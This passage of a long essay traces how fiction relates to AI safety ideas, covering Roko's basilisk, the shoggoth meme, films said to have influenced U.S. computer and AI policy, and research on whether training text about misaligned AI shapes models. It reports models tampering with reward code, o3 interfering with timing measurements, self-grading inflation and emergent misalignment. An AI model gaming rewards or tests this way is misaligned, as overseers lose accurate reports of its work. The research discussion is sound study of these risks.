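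Experiments with language models have begun to show how often this happens. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks where it could cheat, at first by flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 700, without having been trained to edit that code. They called this "reward tampering", now a common term for interfering with the reward process. "Reward hacking" is a wider term for getting a high score by any means the developers didn't intend. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR used the wider term when it reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes interfered with the timing of programs it was supposed to speed up.

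The term "wireheading" is still in use. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applied it to models that grade their own answers. When the grade determined the reward, the models gave themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate, especially in summarising, where it is harder to define a good answer. When the grade no longer affected the reward, most of the inflation went away. Comparing the models to students marking their own work would have illustrated this as well as comparing them to an addict with a wire.

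### What Roko argued

On 23 July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded the year before. The machine in it is a benevolent one, which wants to prevent as much suffering as it can:

1. A powerful and benevolent AI would prevent many deaths, so it would have been better for it to exist sooner.
2. Some people alive today know this and could help by giving money, but do not give all they can.
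3. If these people expected the future AI to punish them for holding back, they would give more.
4. The AI might therefore commit itself to punishing them, although it would leave alone everyone who had never thought about the matter.

The main objection is that nobody gains by carrying out such a threat. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped build it or not, and punishing them uses up resources without making it exist any earlier. An ordinary blackmailer might carry out a threat so that his next victim believes him, but this AI has no need to threaten anyone else, because it has already been built.

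The argument needs a special assumption about decisions to get past this. In Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated since the 1960s, you can take a closed box alone or take it with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box, but only if it foresaw that you would leave the second. You can't change what is in the closed box now, but people who take only that box end up richer. Yudkowsky had proposed a decision theory that recommends taking only the closed box, because it treats your choice as settling what the predictor foresaw. If the AI reasons like this, and people in 2010 are its predictors, it might treat its choice to punish as settling what they expected.

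Let *B* be the value to the AI of one more helper, *C* the value it loses by carrying out a punishment, and *q* the probability that a person's choice to help depended on correctly predicting what the AI would do. Under the special assumption, a policy of punishing is worthwhile only if *qB* is greater than *C*. Without that assumption, the AI would lose *C* by punishing and gain nothing, because it cannot change the past.

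Even on the special assumption, *q* is probably tiny. A person in 2010 could only guess how an unbuilt machine would reason, whereas the predictor in Newcomb's problem is nearly always right. Anyone who resolves to ignore such threats also makes their own *q* zero and gives the AI no reason to threaten them. People can also imagine other future AIs that would punish them for helping the first one, much as critics of Pascal's wager point out that a jealous god might punish belief in a rival.

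Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. He told people not to think in detail about a superintelligence that might blackmail them, because only that could give it a motive. In 2014 he said he had never thought Roko's argument was correct, but had objected to Roko publishing an idea he believed was harmful. The two statements are compatible, though in the later one Yudkowsky played down how seriously he had taken that kind of idea.

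### Who called it a basilisk

Other people later called Roko's argument a basilisk, and it is unclear who did so first. The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a look. David Langford's story "BLIT", published in the British magazine *Interzone* in 1988, is about pictures that kill anyone who sees them, because the brain crashes trying to process them. In later stories on the theme, Langford calls such images basilisks.

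The name probably comes from Langford, directly or indirectly. In his stories people die from taking in information, much as Roko's readers feared harm from understanding an argument, whereas the legendary animal does the killing itself. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), which was popular with the kind of people who read LessWrong, refers to Langford's basilisk by name, so they could have heard of it without reading Langford. The basilisk in one of J. K. Rowling's novels is a less likely source. Yudkowsky was publishing a Harry Potter story in instalments in 2010, but Rowling's basilisk is a snake with a deadly stare and has nothing to do with dangerous ideas.

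Langford's stories contain nothing of Roko's argument about a future AI. Langford's basilisks are pictures that kill people whatever they believe, while Roko's argument could give an AI a motive to punish someone only if that person understood the argument, took it seriously and might act on it.

### The parallel with Harlan Ellison

People looking for the idea behind Roko's basilisk in fiction usually mention Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). A military computer called AM has killed everyone on earth except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. It hates humans because they gave it a mind but no freedom to use it.

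Ellison's story came out 43 years before Roko's post, and Roko may well have known it, but the two share only a computer that torments people. AM punishes people out of revenge, because human beings created it, and has nobody left to deter. Roko's AI would punish people for not creating it soon enough, and the only purpose of the punishment is deterrence. That requires people to have predicted the AI before it existed, which AM's revenge does not.

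Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003) comes closer. Like the basilisk, its superhuman intelligence, the Eschaton, punishes people to protect its own origin. It forbids them to change history in ways that could prevent its creation, and wipes out those who try. But time travel exists in the novel, so the punishment can stop others from changing the past, and Stross doesn't need the basilisk's special assumption.

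Roko's post credits no story. It refers to proposals that LessWrong's members were already discussing, including Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would carry out what humanity would want if it were better informed. Everything distinctive about the argument came from those discussions. The stories by Ellison and Stross therefore anticipated the argument but weren't its source, and Ellison's resembles it only weakly. Popular accounts have probably made the resemblance look stronger by replacing Roko's benevolent AI with a cruel one.

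### Lovecraft's servants and the drawing of 2022

Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, which *Astounding Stories* serialised in 1936. Explorers in Antarctica find the ruined city of an ancient race from the stars, which had bred the shoggoths as labourers. Shoggoths are huge masses of jelly that can grow eyes and limbs as they need them, and at first they obeyed their masters' hypnotic suggestions. Over time they developed stubborn wills of their own and rebelled. Their masters put down the rebellion, but when the explorers arrive, one shoggoth is still alive in the tunnels, and its cry imitates the voices of its dead masters.

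On 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest posted a drawing of two shoggoths. One was labelled "GPT-3". The other wore a small smiling mask, and its label added "RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model continues any text in the same style. In RLHF, people then compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust it to give more of the kind that people prefer. The mask stands for the resulting polite assistant.

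TetraspaceWest told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* in May 2023 that the shoggoth represents something that thinks in a way people don't understand. The comparison did not necessarily mean that a language model was evil or sentient. TetraspaceWest was also thinking of how Lovecraft's most powerful beings are dangerous because they are indifferent to people, and expected the same of powerful AI in the future.

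That fits Lovecraft's cosmic gods better than his shoggoths, who weren't indifferent to their makers and fought a war against them. The novella offers other parallels that would have suited the drawing. The makers bred the shoggoths as servants, and the shoggoths took whatever form their makers suggested and spoke only by imitation. These parallels may have helped TetraspaceWest choose the shoggoth, but the interview doesn't mention them. The artist got the idea of a strange system under a friendly surface from watching language models, and could have read a fuller version of it in "Simulators", an essay Janus posted on LessWrong in September 2022. The drawing is therefore a very successful illustration of an idea that didn't come from fiction.

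### Where the picture misleads

The drawing combines several claims that could be true or false separately. One is that a language model works in an unfamiliar way. There is good evidence for this. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of computations estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. (The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also gave explanations that anyone could have guessed.)

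Another claim is that the friendly behaviour is thin, and some evidence also supported this, at least for the models of the time. Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a base model on only 1,000 examples, and it behaved much like a polished assistant. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly affected the first few words of an answer, so a model made to begin a harmful answer would often finish it. But developers now put far more computation into the later stages of training than they did in 2022, so a small mask is a less accurate picture of the resulting models.

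The weakest part of the shoggoth comparison is the idea that a single creature with its own character is behind the mask. A base model can continue a sermon, a recipe or a murderer's confession, and none of these is more its true voice than the others. Janus's essay makes this point by comparing the model to a simulator that can run many characters.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi objected on other grounds. In a June 2023 article for *The Economist*, they argued that people have lived with shoggoths for centuries, because markets and bureaucracies are also vast, impersonal systems that process human knowledge in ways no one person understands. They saw language models as another such system, which organises what people have written in a new way. If they are right, the shoggoth isn't alien, and people already have some experience, not all of it good,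 of living with systems like it.

### The word and the idea tested separately

The six tests give different results for the words than for the ideas. For each idea, the table uses the best-known work of fiction that people connect with it.

| Test | "Wirehead" | Tampering with reward (Niven) | "Basilisk" | Roko's argument (Ellison) | "Shoggoth" | A strange model under a mask (Lovecraft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
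| Order in time | Passes | Fails for Samuel, passes for Lenat | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Access | Very likely | Unknown | Likely, perhaps through Egan | Likely, but no record | Certain | Certain |
| Specific resemblance | Same word, similar sense | Close | Close: information that harms | Theme only | Same word | Partial |
| Rival sources | None for this sense | Strong: the rats, and the programs themselves | Weak: legend, Rowling | Strong: decision theory | None | Strong: the models, Janus |
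| Record made at the time | None known for the first use | Lenat's article, with no fiction in it | None known | The post, with no fiction in it | The drawing | An interview five months later |
| Difference made | A memorable label | None visible | Publicity | None visible | A famous picture | Little |
| Relation | Naming | Anticipation | Naming, probably from Langford | Anticipation, and a weak one | Naming | Illustration |

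The vocabulary alone wrongly suggests that fiction supplied the field with all of these ideas. Wireheading is the most misleading case. Niven's addict closely resembles the machine that tampers with its reward, but anyone who knew about Olds's work with rats could have thought of either, so the resemblance is weak evidence that one came from the other.

### Whether a borrowed name changes how people reason

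In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the programs understood. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Turner has made a similar complaint about the word "reward", which suggests that a system in training must want whatever its developers call a reward.

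Some experiments suggest that a single metaphor can influence people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had people read a report about crime in an invented city. When the report called crime a beast, people were more likely to recommend policing and punishment than when it called crime a virus. Hardly any said the word had affected them. But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran similar experiments and found no such effect, and later work by Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a fairly small one. The participants also read only one paragraph about an unfamiliar city, whereas a researcher who has used a word for years knows much more about the subject but has also had far longer to get used to the image it evokes.

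A machine that seizes control of its reward may be more dangerous than the word "wirehead" suggests, since the word brings to mind an addict who neglects himself and is no danger to anyone else. Ring and Orseau concluded that once their reinforcement-learning agent has the delusion box, only damage to its code can reduce its reward, so under reasonable assumptions it behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. It might then have reason to stop people from switching it off. Niven's wireheads starve because the pleasure makes them forget to eat, but a machine that plans ahead wouldn't necessarily neglect its own survival.

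Calling Roko's argument a basilisk implies that it harms people who learn of it, which assumes the point in dispute, namely whether the threat works. Even if the threat doesn't work, the argument could frighten people who believe it, and Roko wrote that someone had already had nightmares. The name also made the argument sound worth looking for. In 2014 *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". It is unlikely that *Slate* would have given that title to something described as a doubtful extension of Newcomb's problem. The ban on discussing the argument probably contributed as much to its fame as the name did.

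The shoggoth image affects how people interpret evidence. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. An AI researcher congratulated him on "glimpsing the Shoggoth", as if the mask had slipped. But the chatbot might equally have switched from playing a helpful assistant to playing a jealous lover, a familiar character in its training text.

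In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, in some cases saying AI should enslave humans. An opinion article in *The Wall Street Journal* that June, "The Monster Inside ChatGPT", presented this kind of result as a look beneath the mask. The same month, OpenAI researchers reported that such training strengthened a pattern inside the model that they called a "toxic persona", and that a small amount of further training on good examples largely reversed the change.

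McDermott's method would replace "the shoggoth" with "G0034", leaving only the observation that a little training on bad code made the model's answers malicious in general. That result is worrying, but it doesn't show whether the training uncovered something already there or produced a new character. Developers who believed in a hidden monster would try to keep its mask on, while those who thought training had selected a bad character would look for ways to select a better one.

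## Films said to have moved presidents: WarGames and Mission: Impossible

Journalists have credited two films with prompting presidential orders on computers. One story is that Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* in 1983 and asked whether its plot was possible, which started the work that led to a national directive on computer security. The other is that Joe Biden saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023 and then signed an executive order on AI.

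A film might give an official an idea that nobody in the government had, in which case the idea would appear in government papers only after the screening. It might make him care more about a proposal that his staff already had, which would lead to more meetings and earlier deadlines for that proposal. Or it might change nothing and give his aides a good story for reporters, which would appear in interviews but not in the working papers.

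### Who remembered Reagan's question

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. The military has given the computer control of nuclear missiles because it no longer trusts officers to launch them, but the computer can't tell a game of nuclear war from a real war.

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next evening. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two writers, had arranged the screening. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker recalls that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties, and that he rang Nancy Reagan's office after spotting her in a motorcade.

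The best-known account of what followed is in *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's 2016 history of cyber war. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met cabinet members, sixteen members of Congress and General John Vessey, the country's most senior officer, to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks. He put down his index cards, retold the plot of the film, and asked Vessey, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think".

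Kaplan published this 33 years after the meeting. The chapter doesn't name anyone who remembered the exchange. In his *New York Times* article of the same year, he says that the story comes from "interviews with participants and Reagan Library documents" (quoted in The Loop's *'WarGames' and cybersecurity's debt to a hollywood hack*, 2016).

An account of the meeting written much closer to the time, in the journalist Lou Cannon's 1991 biography of Reagan, does not mention Vessey. The same passage appears in the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991). In it, Reagan asks whether anyone has seen the film, tells the plot with obvious pleasure, and says of the boy, "He had tied into NORAD!" Cannon was arguing that Reagan got his ideas from films, so a question that led to a national directive would have been his best example. But Vessey gave his answer at a later meeting and the directive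 was confidential, so Cannon may not have heard about either.

Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, was at the Camp David screening. He told MEL Magazine that when the film ended, Nancy Reagan broke the silence by asking, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, then explained that he meant the scene in which the boy works a payphone with the ring from a drinks can. Both Reagans may have asked the question, four days apart. Or people retelling the story may have attributed one Reagan's question to the other, an error that Hollins and colleagues produced in the laboratory within a week.

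Reagan's retelling of the plot is therefore well supported. His question to Vessey is plausible but less certain. Kaplan infers from what came next that this question started the work on the directive.

### Computer security before the film

The warning was much older than the film. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who headed the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, gave a paper on the security of networked computers. According to Kaplan, Ware argued that once many people could reach a machine from unprotected places, someone with the right skills could break in at one point and get into the rest of the network. The chief scientist of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, asked his superiors not to burden his team with security. He said it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles.

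The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Its staff knew how deeply they had got into Soviet systems, and some realised that the Soviets could do the same to American ones. They had also found that President Carter's supposedly secure telephone calls passed through microwave links that anyone with the right receiver could pick up. By the end of Carter's presidency, the agency was setting up a Computer Security Center.

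Vessey's staff took Reagan's question to Donald Latham, who had worked at the NSA and was now the Pentagon's liaison with the agency. He already knew the answer, so he could reply within a week.

Ware also connects the film with the policy. Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, went to see him because they doubted that a military computer would be open to public telephone lines. Ware told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. The film and the directive resemble each other partly because both drew on the same small group of experts.

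### What the drafts contain

Reagan signed NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the screening. It replaced a 1977 Carter policy, set up a steering group and a committee, and made the director of the NSA "national manager" for the security of these systems. The directive warns that foreign nations, terrorists and criminals might intercept information or get into systems without permission. It covers break-ins like the boy's but doesn't discuss who or what should be able to launch missiles.

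The film comes closest to AI safety in its treatment of launch control. Lasker says that General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, liked its message about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, because the Pentagon kept pressing him to remove people from launch decisions to save time. If *WarGames* influenced the directive, it did so by showing a teenager hacking into a military computer, rather than by showing that computer mistake a game for a war.

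A surviving CIA routing sheet of 7 September 1983, attached to the White House's draft *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes the project as a revision of Carter's policy. Ken de Graffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group, which first met on 29 August to consider a draft prepared by the NSA. According to the sheet, including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy, and the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

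The dates fit Kaplan's account fairly well. Less than twelve weeks after Reagan retold the film, officials were rewriting a telecommunications policy to add computers. But the NSA stood to gain authority from the change whether or not Reagan had seen the film. Another prompt came that summer, when the FBI tracked down the 414s, a group of young Milwaukee hackers who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a New York cancer hospital.

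The later papers make it look less as if officials were carrying out a president's wish. Notes in a file from the CIA (1983), which run into February 1984, record that the agency's deputy director had got computer security taken out of the draft. Then the NSA produced a new version with "all the things we were against" back in it. An official who knew that the president had personally asked for the computer part would have had a strong argument against the CIA, but nobody in these notes uses it, and neither they nor the routing sheet mention *WarGames*. (They are short and partly censored, so this is only weak evidence.)

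Congress was moving in the same direction. In October 1983 its auditors, the General Accounting Office, testified that the government needed a comprehensive policy, according to a summary of *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (1983). After Reagan signed the directive, the office found it consistent with a House subcommittee's main recommendations, according to a summary of *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985).

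The directive did more than some later accounts suggest. The Systems Security Steering Group issued its *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* under the directive's authority in October 1986, so at least part of the structure was operating, although MEL Magazine states that privacy concerns kept the directive's committee from ever forming. Congress did object to giving the NSA power over civilian computers, and in 1987 it passed a law that took that power away.

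### Sooner, or not at all

The American government already had the idea that outsiders could break into its computers before *WarGames*. The film may have made the idea a higher priority, but that effect is harder to measure because it depends on when one looks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a neglected proposal has a 5% chance of adoption in any quarter, and that a film raises this to 20% for one year. After that year, the chance that the government has adopted it is 59% with the film (1 − 0.8⁴) and 19% without it (1 − 0.95⁴), a difference of 40 percentage points. After ten years, the figures are about 94% and 87%. The film's effect is therefore large after one year and small after ten. If the film had supplied an idea that nobody else would have had, the chance of adoption without it would have stayed at zero.

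David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, thinks scientific advisers often want a film to make an issue a higher priority. In the oral history he describes a "WarGames effect", in which advisers help make a frightening film so that the public will support action. His example is the asteroid films of 1998, whose advisers hoped people would stop giggling at the subject. Ware doesn't quite fit the pattern, since the writers came to him.

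The evidence for an effect on Congress is more direct. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who has written about the film, told the magazine that committees watched clips from *WarGames* in hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, and that legislators called it a realistic picture of the threat. Public records from the time show that legislators used the film as an illustration after they had already decided to hold a hearing, although it may also have helped the bills pass.

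Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, and says the president watched them to be entertained. As a former aide, Weinberg has a reason to deny it, since the claim makes Reagan look foolish. Reagan's diary also shows that at least one film did more than entertain him. In October 1983, after watching *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, he wrote that it had left him greatly depressed. The entry is stronger evidence for having been written that day, but it records only his mood, not a decision.

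### What Bruce Reed said about Biden

The claim about Biden rests on one remark by Bruce Reed, then deputy White House chief of staff. The Associated Press article *Biden wants to move fast on AI safeguards* (2023) reports Reed's account that he and the president watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. Reed added that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

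Reed was well placed to know. He saw the film with Biden, and a profile called *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that he led the work on the order. He also spoke within months of the screening, not decades later. But his sentence takes for granted that Biden was worried beforehand, and it doesn't connect the film with the order. The connection came from other people:

- The Independent reported that the film had "boosted" Biden's existing concerns.
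- *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), on a military news site, called his latest push on AI "in part inspired" by it.
- Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's villain "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order.
- Bergeson (2023), writing for the film press, had the film "allegedly" inspiring the order.

All four go back to Reed's interview, so the claim has only one source. Three of them go beyond what he said.

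| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | Vice-President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies at the White House, and Biden drops in |
| 12 July 2023 | *Dead Reckoning* opens in American cinemas |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments on AI safety, and the White House says it is developing an executive order |
| 26 October 2023 | Biden and his aides go over the final text |
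| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, and the Associated Press publishes Reed's remark |
| 20 January 2025 | Donald Trump revokes the order on his first day back in office |

The exact date of the screening is unknown, but Reed placed it after the film's release in July, according to Modern Diplomacy's *White House says 'Mission: Impossible' increased Joe Biden's concerns about AI* (2023). Biden therefore saw the film at most nine days before the White House announced that an order was on the way, and quite possibly after the announcement. Harris said at the signing that she and Biden had been holding meetings since before generative AI caught the world's attention, according to the transcript of Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023).

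### The Entity and the executive order

The film's villain, the Entity, is an AI that has escaped everyone's control. It sinks a submarine by feeding the crew false sensor readings, gets into security systems around the world, and imitates a friend's voice to send the hero the wrong way. Governments compete to capture it, each hoping to use it against the others.

Some parts of the order come close to this. It required companies to report their safety tests of the most capable models to the government, and its definition of such models included any that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which describes the Entity quite well. The definition also covered models capable of powerful cyber attacks. The order required the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-made content, which might help against faked voices.

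But all of these had sources outside the film. The companies had already agreed in July to test their models for cyber abilities and the capacity to copy themselves, and to develop watermarks for AI-made audio and images. They and the White House must have worked out most of the terms before the film opened. Researchers had been warning about deceptive systems for years. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had heard real voice cloning, which needs only three seconds of someone's speech, and had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog. Having heard a machine imitate a real person, Biden didn't need the film to know it was possible.

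The rest of the order dealt with privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and workers, which have little to do with the film's plot. The order left military uses of AI, the subject of the film's opening scene, mostly to a separate memorandum.

The film could still have made Biden more impatient. Jeff Zients, his chief of staff, recalled him saying that the government could not move at its normal pace on AI. But the Associated Press attributes the hurry to Biden's belief that the government had acted too late on social media. It also describes months of briefings, including two meetings of his science advisers and two of his cabinet. The film can have added only a little to all that, though it made a much bigger difference to the news coverage, since few newspapers would have run a headline about meetings of science advisers.

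| Test | *WarGames* and NSDD-145 | *Dead Reckoning* and Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Passes for the directive, fails for the idea, which Ware had published in 1967 | Passes for the signing, fails for most of the provisions |
| Access | Certain: several accounts, including one by a man in the room | Certain: Reed watched it with him |
| Specific resemblance | Partial: break-ins, but not control of missiles | Partial: deception and faked voices, in a few provisions |
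| Rival sources | Strong: Ware, the NSA, Soviet eavesdropping, the 414s | Strong: the July commitments, briefings, demonstrations |
| Record made at the time | None known that connects the film with the directive | Reed's interview, which is about Biden's worries and not the order |
| Difference made | Perhaps an earlier start | None visible, perhaps a little urgency |
| Most likely effect | Raised the priority of an existing idea | A good story for reporters |

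Neither text names a film. The European Parliament did name Asimov in a recital, but this had no effect. When officials say they have read or watched a work, as some have said of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, this meets only one of the six tests, access.

The conclusion about *WarGames* applies to the government and may not hold for Reagan himself. By Cannon's account, he told the congressmen that he didn't understand computers very well, and nothing suggests that he had thought about people breaking into them before that weekend. The film may well have given him the idea, even though Latham and Ware had known about the danger for years. Biden, by contrast, already knew about the risks of AI before he saw *Mission: Impossible*. For Reagan, a note from June 1983 in which Vessey's staff passed the question to Latham would be better evidence than all the later interviews, particularly if it included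 the president's reason for asking.

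## Stories about AI in the training data of AI

A large language model's training data includes plot summaries and reviews of *WarGames*, arguments about whether the film was realistic, and similar text about thousands of other stories in which machines turn on people. Some researchers suspect that training on descriptions of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, can lead models to behave that way. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. Researchers can test for the effect by training the same model with and without the text and comparing the results, which a historian studying Szilard or Turing cannot do.

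### From predicting text to playing an AI

The next token (a word or part of a word) in a text often depends on who is speaking, so a language model that predicts well has to learn what a nurse, a pirate or a politician is likely to say. Its training text also contains a lot about AI systems, so the model learns what they are likely to say and do.

This stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model to answer as one character, a helpful assistant that is itself an AI. In a situation that post-training didn't cover, the model may fall back on how AI systems behave in the text it learned from. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour a pretrained model draws on when asked to play a particular character.

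A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose a model gives a weight of 10% to a scheming AI character and 90% to an honest one, and the schemer would use blackmail 80% of the time while the honest AI never would. The model then blackmails someone in 8% of runs. Post-training on ordinary chats might cut the schemer's weight in chats to 0.5%, which gives a blackmail rate of 0.4%, but leave the weight at 10% when the model is handling a company's email. If the prompt reads like the opening of a thriller, the weight might rise to 50% and the rate to 40%. This calculation only illustrates the hypothesis, because real models don't contain a list of characters with weights that anyone can look up.

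The hypothesis is that models apply what they have read about AI systems to their own behavior, and that this influence survives post-training. Either claim could be false on its own.

### Turner's essay

Alex Turner's essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025) is the best-known statement of the idea. His main example was a blog post, rather than a story, which argues that powerful models will probably have bad goals. A model that learns to predict such a post might become more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner also worried that such posts could help a model evade measures meant to control it. If he is right, some of the harmful text comes from people who are trying to prevent misalignment.

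Turner wanted researchers to build a dataset for measuring self-fulfilling misalignment in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale. If the effect proved real, he thought an AI company should try the remedies on a large scale. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought the effect was probably minor. It argued that pretraining influences a model's alignment less than the later stages do, and that any one piece of writing is a tiny fraction of the training data. Models already train on thousands of stories about good and bad AIs, and on millions about good and bad people. If the worry proved justified, companies could filter their data, which would be easier than getting everyone to stop writing about the subject.

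The project has an interest in this conclusion because its scenario is the kind of text in question. But the conclusion is right about single works. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or one part in nearly four million of a training set of 500 billion tokens. This doesn't rule out an effect from the whole genre, which the hypothesis is mostly about.

Turner's essay clearly influenced the research that followed. Tice and colleagues named it in their acknowledgements, along with Janus's "Simulators" and two others, and wrote that their paper "would not have materialised without these essays". Few people in the earlier cases recorded their influences so clearly at the time.

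### Documents about a model that cheats

Earlier in 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had tested the first claim in preliminary work called *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had a model write two large sets of documents about Anthropic's AI, Claude, one saying that Claude often cheats to get a high score (reward hacking) and the other saying that it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking without showing an example of it, and they use the relevant keywords about equally often, so a difference in their effects should come from what they claim about Claude.

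The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, three times through. They then gave the models tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications, where a model could exaggerate the features. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after those about an honest one. In Haiku, a separate small model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. The exceptions were one mid-sized model, which did not cheat more after the first set, and the smallest model, which did not cheat less after the second.

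The documents affected the models' written reasoning even more. The share of the largest model's responses that included reasoning about getting reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% with the first set of documents, and to 2.2% with the second. The second set may have had this effect because some of its documents say that doing what users want is the best way to maximise reward.

The second claim had less support. Hu and colleagues put Haiku through several kinds of realistic post-training, which removed nearly all of the increase in its worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with the code that graded its answers. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, some too small to be sure of.

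These documents resembled ordinary web pages, not stories, and made false claims about Claude, so the experiment is about false information. Marsh, Meade and Roediger found that people can pick up false claims from short stories too, but Hu and colleagues did not test whether a model learns the same way from a story about an invented robot. They also used 150 million tokens of documents about one habit of one AI, a large volume that they consider a key limitation.

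### Training models with more or less text about AI

Tice and colleagues pretrained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each, and changed only the text about AI. One version had ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. The other two had the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. In the main stage of pretraining, that 1% was 5 billion tokens, or about as much text as 38,000 novels.

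The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly serve its own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect spread to new situations. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before post-training.

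| Text about AI in the training data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The study's best evidence that human writing about AI makes models choose worse actions comes from removing ordinary text about AI. But the researchers removed films, news, forum posts and research papers together, so the result can't show how much of the difference fiction caused. Even a filter that removed only fiction would also remove facts about the world, and a model that has read little about AI may answer differently because it doesn't know what an AI is supposed to be. On a separate personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to random guessing.

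Adding documents about misaligned AI had a surprisingly small effect. The model had trained on an average of 2,780 documents about each situation in the first group, yet its misalignment rate there rose by only six percentage points, to about the 50% expected by chance. In the other situations it didn't rise at all. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which spread to situations they did not cover. This suggests that a lack of good examples may matter more than the presence of bad ones, which are what people usually worry about in science fiction.

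After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given added good documents. But the model given added bad documents now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of such behaviour. When they added the bad documents only near the end of training, some of the harm survived post-training.

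The researchers trained each version only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Their error bars cover different wordings of the questions, but not chance differences between training runs. The models were too weak for tests that required them to act, so the study measured which action they chose when answering written questions.

### What happened when they used stories

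Fiction was only part of the main experiment's documents, which included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film summaries. In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report a separate test of long-form fiction. One collection had 5,219 texts made from public-domain fiction with good AI characters added, such as a happy and steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. A second had 28,872 stories, set in many times and places, about a virtuous being whose name is an invented label.

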